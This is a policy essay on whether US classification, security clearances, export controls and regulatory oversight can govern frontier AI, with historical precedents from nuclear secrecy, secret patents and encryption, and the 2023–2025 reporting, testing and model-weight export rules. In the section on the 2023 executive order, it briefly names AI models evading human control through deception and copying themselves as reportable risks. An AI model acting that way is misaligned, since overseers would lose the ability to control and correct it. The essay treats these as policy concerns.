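# Whether frontier AI development can be brought under government security and oversight systems

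## What it would mean to bring AI development under government security and oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these models, mostly with private money. The federal government has long controlled dangerous knowledge by classifying information, vetting the people who may see it, licensing exports, and inspecting or licensing hazardous industries. Lawyers and officials disagree about how far these controls apply to frontier AI, how much further the government could extend them, and whether extending them would make anyone safer.

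Suppose a company with no defence contract uses its own money to train a model that can find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Banks and hospitals would want to use the model to patch their systems, and a foreign intelligence service would want to use it to break in. Some of the company's engineers are citizens of Canada, India and China. Which government body may look at the model, stop its release, or decide who works on it?

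As of late 2026, no single body can examine a company's AI model, block foreign access to it, and choose the company's staff. The National Security Agency (NSA) can examine the model if the company agrees. The Commerce Department can try to block foreign access under export law, though its authority to do so is contested. No agency chooses the company's staff, although export rules can bar a particular engineer from particular files. Four bodies of law govern these matters, and each applies under different conditions.

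### Classification and clearances

Classification is the government's formal marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosure. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows an official to classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have classification authority. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The subject must fall into one of eight listed categories. The official must also judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. The level depends on the expected damage, with Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage.

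The software-flaw model would plausibly meet the conditions on subject and damage. The eight categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, as well as the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. The obstacle is ownership, because a model that a company built with its own money and keeps on its own servers does not belong to the government, and no official can classify it. Officials also cannot classify basic research that has no clear link to national security. Nuclear weapons data are the main exception, because Congress passed a separate secrecy law for them in 1946.

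The government can still classify some of what people learn about the model, such as test results, while the model itself stays on sale. If NSA staff test the model and write a report on what it can break, the government may classify that report because it produced it. A government contractor that finds information it thinks should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

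A security clearance is a government decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Under the federal contractor rules in the eCFR, the employee also needs a specific reason to see the material and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The employer must determine that access is essential to a classified contract, and may not request clearances to build a "cache of cleared employees". Non-citizens are almost entirely excluded. The government can grant a non-citizen a limited access authorization if a contract urgently needs rare skills and no suitable citizen is readily available, but this does not cover Top Secret or intelligence information.

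The company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance. The eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets the conditions. The government must have a legitimate need for the company to have access. The company must be an American entity, located in the United States, with cleared people in its senior management and security posts, and free of foreign ownership or influence that officials judge incompatible with the national interest. It cannot apply for itself, so a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it.

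These clearance rules govern who may see government secrets. The software-flaw company holds none, so its engineers have nothing to be cleared for. If it won a classified contract, a small cleared team could do that work while everyone else kept handling the same model without clearances.

### Export control

Export controls can apply to privately owned items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the user and the use. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the Commerce Department's rules for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and keeps a list of controlled items, sorted into numbered categories. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the State Department's stricter rules for weapons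 and related technical data.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, part of the EAR, a company can export something without sending it abroad. If it releases controlled source code or technology to a foreign person who is in America, it makes a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons, so an Indian engineer with a green card raises no deemed export issue, though a colleague on a work visa may. Under the ITAR, according to a legal note on JD Supra, a release of technical data is an export to every country where the person holds, or has ever held, citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who grew up a Chinese citizen and later became a Canadian is therefore treated as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Chinese and Canadian under the ITAR. Just Security's *Vetting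 Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points out that the ITAR carry a policy of denial for Chinese nationals, so this difference can determine whether the engineer gets access.

BIS can also restrict a single company's exports by sending it an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for named exports. This requires no general rule or public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these letters as usually sent privately to American firms about selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and often followed by public restrictions. In June 2026 Commerce used such a letter to cut off foreign access to two models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers.

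### Regulatory oversight

Regulatory oversight means that a company must report to an agency, admit inspectors, undergo audits or hold a licence because of what it does. A reactor operator needs a licence even if every employee is American and every blueprint is public. Of the four systems, regulatory oversight has the least control over frontier AI. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, attributes this partly to funding. The government had inside knowledge of earlier technologies because it funded and helped to develop them, whereas private companies hold the important information about frontier models.

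President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (White House, 2026) sets out a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of cyber abilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order says this section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. But it left agencies' existing powers unchanged, so it did not bar the letter that Commerce sent Anthropic ten days later.

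Even within Commerce, different offices are responsible for testing a model and for stopping it. S&P Global reported an exchange in July 2026 in which a questioner pressed the head of BIS, Under Secretary Kessler, on whether the bureau had done its own analysis of the Anthropic models. Kessler replied that another part of the department handles assessment, and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

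### What there is to control

A government might want to control six things in AI development. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Training methods are the know-how for producing weights. Chips provide the computing power, and people have the know-how. Outputs are the answers a model gives. Remote access is how most customers use a model. They send a request over the internet, and the developer's computers send back a reply.

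The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, regards weights as the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would not affect customers, who never receive the file. It would instead restrict the developer's own foreign staff, perhaps including the researchers best able to repair the model's safeguards. Weights also lack a settled place on the BIS list. The Biden administration wrote a rule to give them one, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

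An individual model output can fall under the EAR. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" for, among other things, the development or use of a controlled item, and a model's answer may contain such information. For the software-flaw company, this problem arises well before release. Just Security notes that an employee who tests the model for chemical, biological or cyber dangers may receive controlled information during the test. The company cannot always know in advance whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR.

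Remote access is harder to bring under export controls. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Fable is one of the Anthropic models) explains why an exchange with a chatbot may not involve one. The user sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Commerce could reply by pointing to distillation, in which somebody trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough answers amount to a partial copy, access begins to look like a transfer. But BIS excludes object code (the version of a program that a computer executes) from the deemed-export rule, even though programmers can laboriously work backwards from it to source code.

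In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreign remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads the vote as a sign that existing law did not already cover such use. The vote is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes grant an agency powers it already has, but together with the treatment of object code it makes the broad reading of "release" difficult to defend.

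Export law clearly covers chips, and until 2026 it applied to little else in AI. In November BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule concerns customers who rent computing power. It does not settle the legal position of someone in Shanghai who only queries an American model, although people call both "remote access".

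The table matches each target with the system that reaches it most naturally.

| Target | Most natural system | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Export control (EAR) | Commerce withdrew the rule that would have listed them; a control would fall on foreign staff and miss ordinary customers |
| Training methods | Classification, if the government commissions or controls the work; otherwise export control | Published material and most basic research fall outside |
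| Chips | Export control (EAR) | Does not govern what American companies do with chips at home |
| People | Clearances for classified work; deemed-export licences for foreign staff | No clearance without a classified need; no export licence for citizens or permanent residents |
| Outputs | Export control (EAR or ITAR), one answer at a time | The developer often cannot tell beforehand which answers qualify |
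| Remote access to a model | Regulatory oversight, through conditions on release | Government testing is voluntary; the export-law route depends on a doubtful reading of "release" |

### Coverage, extension and effect

People who argue about these systems often treat three separate questions as one: whether existing law already covers AI development, whether the government could extend it, and whether extending it would work.

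Existing law covers only parts of AI development, namely advanced chips, some outputs, and foreign employees who handle controlled technology. A company needs no federal licence or clearance to train a powerful model in the United States if it uses its own money and an American staff and sells access only to Americans.

The government could extend its existing controls in several ways. BIS can add model weights to its list, or send more letters, without new legislation. A president can rewrite the classification order, but imposing secrecy on privately owned research would probably require a statute, which would still have to comply with the First Amendment. On licensing, Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is to switch frontier models on and off.

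Whether extending government security systems to frontier AI would work depends more on engineering and staffing than on law. CSET warns that developing even the option to secure some weights against state-level attackers could take years, because it is hard to protect a model while many untrusted users are using it. Classifying the weights would not shorten that work. On staffing, Just Security cites a CSET estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A rule that excluded the non-citizens among them would slow the developers whose lead the government wants to protect.

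An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. BIS can halt access to a model by sending a letter, as happened to Anthropic, but this does not show that the EAR authorise the letter or that the letter reduces the danger. Similarly, a lawyer who shows that remote access falls outside the EAR has not shown that the access is harmless or that Congress should leave the law as it is.

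Some advocates of government control also argue that such measures can work only if they are in place before models spread or advance too far. If securing weights takes years, this claim matters in deciding whether to begin before the legal questions are settled.

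## 1946 to 2000: secrecy and export law applied to private research

American officials tried several times before 2000 to control knowledge produced by private people. Advocates of state control over AI tend to cite nuclear secrecy, and the 2024 and 2025 proposals for a "Manhattan Project" for AI take their name from the wartime bomb programme. Opponents tend to cite encryption, where officials spent about 25 years trying to restrict academics and exporters and then largely stopped. A law on secret patents gets less attention, although officials use it far more often than they have used nuclear secrecy against private researchers.

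### Restricted Data

Physicists kept nuclear research secret before any law required it. Around 1940, Leo Szilard and others held back papers that might have helped Germany build a bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI, describes one such paper, which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, switched to heavy water and never had enough of it.

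Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act protects Restricted Data, meaning all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified them. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because they are secret from the moment anyone works them out, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Steven Aftergood's *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (Secrecy News, 2001) describes a hypothetical private citizen who sketches a bomb design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim.

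Anyone who discloses Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States, or have reason to believe the data will be used to injure it or to help a foreign nation. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

Officials have seldom applied the Act to private inventions. One early case involved KMS Fusion, a Michigan company that hoped to produce energy by firing lasers at pellets of hydrogen fuel. The physicist Keith Brueckner told Wellerstein (*Interview of Keith Brueckner*, 2008) that in 1969 officials of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, ordered him to stop because his work was classified. He and the company's chief executive appealed to the commissioners, who let the research continue as a classified project. Brueckner put the delay at a few months and thought the Commission had treated him fairly, though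 Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a different impression. Brueckner already had ties to the government. He had learned how the hydrogen bomb worked as a government consultant in 1953, and a Commission grant had paid for his first laser calculations.

The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) is a clearer case. An Australian company had been developing a laser method of enriching uranium since 1992, and an American company, USEC, had bought rights to it in 1996. The Secretary of Energy declared parts of the method Restricted Data, and the owners did not object. Officials later told Secrecy News that the department had classified at least one similar laser process, and that a 1972 notice instructed "any person" with a working method of separating isotopes to report it. Unlike a magazine publisher, these companies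 probably had little to gain from contesting the decision, since a firm that enriches uranium needs the government's permission for much else.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

In February 1979 an editor of *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. They found Restricted Data in it and offered to help rewrite the sensitive passages. The magazine refused, and on March 8 the government sued to stop publication. *'Born Classified'*, written that month by the media lawyer Goodale (1979), pointed out that the government's theory did not require it to prove that anyone had leaked the information or had ever classified it. Under that theory, the article only had to meet the statutory definition, and the publisher had to have the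 state of mind that the Act describes.

The magazine relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that forbid publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

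In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), District Judge Warren decided that Morland's article met this test. He distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and which no statute covered. His main argument was the "disparity of risk": wrongly stopping the magazine would damage an important right, but a later court could correct that error, while wrongly allowing publication could result in a nuclear war that nobody could undo.

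Warren thought the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of gifted scientists. But he found that it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He weighed a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe against a certain loss of liberty, and ruled for restraint because the possible catastrophe was so large. This reasoning could justify almost any restraint if the feared outcome is bad enough, but in this case sworn evidence from weapons experts and the known effects of hydrogen bombs limited it.

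The injunction, issued on March 26, soon looked futile. The defendants showed that two weapons reports, declassified by mistake, had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years. The parties agreed that one contained all three concepts the government regarded as the essential secret of the bomb. In June Warren still refused to lift the injunction. He held that the mistake had not put the reports into the public domain, and said he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them.

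In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that included a diagram of a hydrogen bomb and a list of its main components. The government immediately dropped its case, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether Congress may make a private citizen's own deductions secret. Warren's order therefore shows what one judge was willing to do, and other courts do not have to follow it.

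### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works, and the Act lets the government stop that publication. The patent office passes sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. Some orders only forbid export, while others require the inventor to tell nobody and to store the application like a classified document.

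*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) is a hostile account of how the Invention Secrecy Act worked. Congress had written the Act for wartime, but President Truman's 1950 declaration of emergency kept secrecy orders in force for 27 years without review. The defence agencies' patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders, and only 29 people had claimed compensation since 1945. No court had reviewed an order or tested the Act against the First Amendment. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) still called orders against private inventors constitutionally suspect because they are prior restraints.

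Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, compared with 6,149 at the end of 1958. Agencies obtained 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, up from 45 in fiscal 2020. None of the 356 applied to a private inventor, compared with 25 of the new orders the year before. The new orders are a tiny share of the roughly 600,000 applications the office receives each year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

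The Act does not apply to an inventor who never applies for a patent. The House committee gave the example of a paint that kept barnacles off warships. In 1950 a Navy lawyer testified that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint without fear that they would copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application would disclose "the complete story". A company with such a paint can sell it and keep the recipe as a trade secret, which the law protects without requiring publication.

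AI developers also rely on trade secrets. *Can You Keep an AI Secret*, by the lawyer Gatto, describes these as a growing part of their legal protection, partly because patents and copyrights cover AI poorly. Customers receive only a model's answers, not the model itself, though those answers can be used to train a second model, a process called distillation. The government could apply the Act to a training method that a company tried to patent, but the company can avoid this by not filing.

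### The dispute over encryption

Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. The NSA intercepts foreign messages and protects American ones, so it had two reasons to worry when university researchers began designing strong codes in the 1970s. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not break, and published research might expose weaknesses in codes that Americans were using.

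The first open clash came in 1977, before a symposium of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that a letter warned the institute that presenting papers on cryptography might violate the Arms Export Control Act. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would support them.

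Officials also tried imposing secrecy orders on inventions. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone but federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received an order on a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within the year.

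Research funding gave officials another way to restrict publication. In 1980 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, told the National Science Foundation that open publication of work proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both men, but Adleman had to let it review potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT, Rivest's university, objected to this clause and negotiated a different one.

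In the same year a group of academics, joined by the NSA's general counsel, looked for a compromise. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers before publication but rejected it, partly because members could not judge the need for secrecy without seeing classified evidence. It proposed instead that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. Davida dissented, fearing that voluntary review would become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with their authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through.

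Export law remained in force throughout. The State Department classed encryption as a munition, so exporting it required the same kind of licence as exporting weapons. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials applied the rules on technical data even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend. By 1996, software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad and online businesses needed it to protect payments. Wallerstein had anticipated part of this problem in 1982, noting that too much secrecy could leave American business exposed to sabotage.

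Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In 1996 a district court held that source code is speech. Later that year President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's milder rules, but Bernstein still needed a licence to put his code online. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him in a decision limited to source code. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion.

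Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed the rules. From January 2000 companies could export mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a technical review, and anyone could post public source code online after notifying the government. Bernstein never got a final ruling. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for a course, had also sued. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court said judges should also consider what the code can do, and it sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed. As in 1979, the government gave way before the Supreme Court could decide the question.

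### How far the precedents apply to AI

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, argues that a model that outputs instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if every piece came from public sources, as Morland's did. Perhaps only the answers are secret if the developer keeps the weights and can filter the answers. Published weights might themselves be born secret, because users can extract the information and filtering is extremely difficult. The developer would also need the required state of mind, but Warren largely inferred that from the danger of the information, and AI companies have publicly warned of this danger. Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers where the threshold lies and how to test for it. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach once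 ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

Their argument is plausible for nuclear information, but it does not apply to general methods of training a capable model, which are not data about atomic weapons. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has authority to classify AI research and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Courts increasingly require a clear statute before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

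A statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would face different conditions, including who owns the research. By 1946 the government had built the bomb in its own programme and employed most of the people who knew how to build one. In cryptography it had lost that dominance, but it still paid for much academic research and could attach conditions to grants. Private companies now pay for most frontier AI work and own the results. Their position is closer to that of the cryptographers who voluntarily sent papers to the NSA, or of Szilard's colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar choice in December 2026, when they withheld cryptographic findings.

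Wallerstein warned that the cryptography arrangement might not suit other fields. Only a few dozen researchers worked on cryptography, publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the work because it used cryptography itself. Thousands of people publish AI research, so reviewing their papers would take far more work. Reviewing models looks more feasible, because only a few companies build the most capable ones. The NSA also has expertise relevant to assessing a model's cyber abilities, though less for assessing its knowledge of biology.

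Physical materials helped nuclear secrecy more than the law's wording suggests. Hansen's letter revealed the bomb's design, but a reader still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and the industry that Warren described, to build one. Encryption had no such bottleneck because anyone with a computer could run it. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which a government can track and license. Running a finished model takes far fewer, and a thief can copy its weights without using up any scarce material. Mark and Scher add that better methods may eventually let developers train powerful models on less specialised hardware. Before training, chip controls therefore resemble nuclear controls, but once the weights leak, the government's position is closer to the one it had with encryption.

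The skill needed to train AI models is also more widespread than the skill needed to build a hydrogen bomb was in 1979. Only five countries had the bomb then, 26 years after the first American test by Warren's count, and he treated scarce expertise as one reason why delay was worthwhile. Universities teach many of the techniques used to train AI models, and a large share of leading researchers in the United States come from abroad. Secrecy could still protect a recent discovery inside one company, as it protected the graphite result, but a law making the whole field secret would come after most of it had been published.

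Mark and Scher distinguish between secrecy and licensing under the First Amendment. They expect a court to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a prior restraint like the one in the *Progressive* case, so the government would need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The destructive power of hydrogen bombs was beyond dispute, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI. They also found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

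A requirement to get a licence before releasing a model would probably face an easier test. Courts accept licensing schemes that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, judges can review them, and the government has to justify a refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think this precedent would support rules against AI help with biological weapons. They concede that some judges may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

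They also expect the protection to vary between parts of an AI system. Engineers write and discuss training algorithms, so the First Amendment probably covers these much as it covered Snuffle. Nobody reads or debates the individual numbers in a set of weights, which resemble the machine-executable form of a program. The comparison makes sense, but it relies partly on the withdrawn Ninth Circuit opinion. Later cases give it firmer support. One court let a prosecution proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech. Others have upheld limits on code for defeating copy protection. These judges cared mainly about what the code could do, which suggests that a narrow control on dangerous weights has a better chance in court than a ban on research papers.

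Even under a valid law, rules could come too slowly. The White House may ordinarily take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review may take 90 more. These steps alone can take seven or eight months. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive much of this procedure for AI. It already has exceptions for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs. The Commerce Department can act faster still by sending an "is informed" letter.

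## 2023 to May 2025: reporting duties, voluntary testing and export controls on model weights

Congress passed no general law on frontier AI in these years, so the Biden administration relied on existing powers. It used a Cold War industrial law to make developers report on their models, set up an office in the Commerce Department to test models with developers' agreement, and used export law to restrict where companies could send model weights. Of these three measures, only the testing was still in effect at the end of May 2025.

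### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 led to duties for private companies. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to secure the country's defence. The Act is best known for letting the government put its orders ahead of those from a factory's other customers, but it also lets the government collect information from industry.

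The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", or that had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its safeguards blocked these uses.

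Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report whatever they had found about biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy itself. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, even if they had not trained a model on it.

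The order required companies to report to Commerce but did not make them get permission before releasing a model. The company in the earlier example, whose model finds software flaws, would have had to give Commerce its test results but could then have released the model whatever they showed.

A second part of section 4.2 required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. This part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president control foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

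President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). BIS had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the developers' reports quarterly, but never finalized it. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

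### What 10^26 operations measures

The order defined dangerous models by their capabilities, which cannot be tested before a model exists. Until Commerce set a better criterion, the reporting duty therefore applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion individual calculations, such as multiplications). A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens is just above the threshold.

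The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum speed, so they would take longer.

The threshold is practical because developers set a "compute budget" before training begins, as BIS later pointed out, so they know in advance whether they will cross it. More computing power also tends to produce a more capable model when the design stays the same.

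But BIS itself acknowledged in January 2025 that private advances in training methods had let some developers get more capability out of the same computing power. As methods improve, the models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable. The count also leaves out operations a model performs after training, although some models give much better answers when they compute for longer before replying. Distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability for far less computation.

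The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because even a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Even a perfect measure of general ability would not show whether a model has learned something dangerous, how well its safeguards work or who can use it.

These weaknesses matter less when crossing the threshold only means filing a report. The developer of a harmless model has to do some paperwork, and officials can ask about the other models reported. But in 2025 BIS used the same threshold to determine whether a company could export its model, which makes the weaknesses more serious.

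### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, and the institute had no power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. The institute did voluntarily publish some results, including those from tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it ran with its British counterpart.

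Companies had a reason to cooperate, because the government knows things about weapons that they do not. CSET describes a 2024 memorandum between the Commerce and Energy departments under which the institute and the national laboratories use classified data to assess chemical and biological risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A company without access to nuclear secrets has no good way to check whether its models can reveal them, and this testing partly meets Zhang and Henderson's demand that officials help developers find out.

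Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed on October 24, 2024, formalized these arrangements. It made the institute the main contact for companies seeking voluntary testing of their models. It also directed the NSA to develop fast classified tests of models' cyber abilities and gave the Energy Department similar work on nuclear risks. Such memoranda direct federal agencies and place no duties on private companies. NSM-25 remained in effect under Trump until his administration replaced it in 2026.

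The institute survived too. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and gave it more work on national security and American competitiveness. Testing remained voluntary, and CAISI signed further agreements in 2026.

Britain's institute also dates from November 2023 and depends on companies' consent. It was much better funded. It grew out of a task force with £100 million, while Congress gave the American institute about $10 million for 2024. The British government also renamed its institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025.

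### The export control on model weights

In the Biden administration's last full week, the Bureau of Industry and Security used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule included what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on model weights. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

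Much of the rule concerned chips. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but largely exempted buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under existing strict controls. Most other countries each got a quota for 2025 to 2027 equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and approved data centre companies could get considerably more. BIS set the quotas for approved companies so that their clusters would stay about a year behind the largest ones.

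BIS added entry 4E091 to its control list, which required a licence to send the weights of some closed models abroad. It covered models with unpublished weights that were trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS would normally approve applications for the 18 allies and refuse the rest. It chose this strict policy because a single leak could be permanent, and because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards more easily than someone who only uses the model online.

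The rule also applied to weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. A French developer that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to an Indian customer.

The exemptions were broad:

- **Published weights.** BIS judged that open models did more good than harm for the time being, and knew of none above the threshold.
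- **Closed models weaker than the best open one.** A thief would have no reason to steal these. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to judge which models qualified.
- **Open models with limited further training.** A company could add up to 25 percent to the original training, or 2×10^25 operations if that was more.
- **Remote access.** Foreign customers could go on using even the most advanced models over the internet.
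- **Foreign staff.** Companies based in the United States or an allied country needed no deemed-export licence for their own employees.
- **Secure storage abroad.** The same companies could keep weights in most countries without a licence if the facility met certain security standards.

By exempting foreign staff, BIS avoided the problem Rozenshtein raised, that a control on weights would fall mainly on a developer's own researchers. The software-flaw company could have kept its Indian and Chinese engineers, sold online access to a Brazilian bank and stored the weights in its own secure data centre in Brazil. It would have needed a licence to give the bank the weights file.

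The exemption for open models was a larger weakness. A developer could escape the control by publishing a model's weights, which would make them available to everyone BIS wanted to keep them from. Each stronger open model would also have freed more closed models from the control. BIS said it would monitor the risks from open models and reconsider the exemption if those risks grew.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because it thought a control could still work at that level, not because models became dangerous there. It thought some models below the threshold already had worrying abilities, but it did not control them because their weights were stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models. The government never enforced the control, so it is unknown whether it would have worked.

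### What remained on the books

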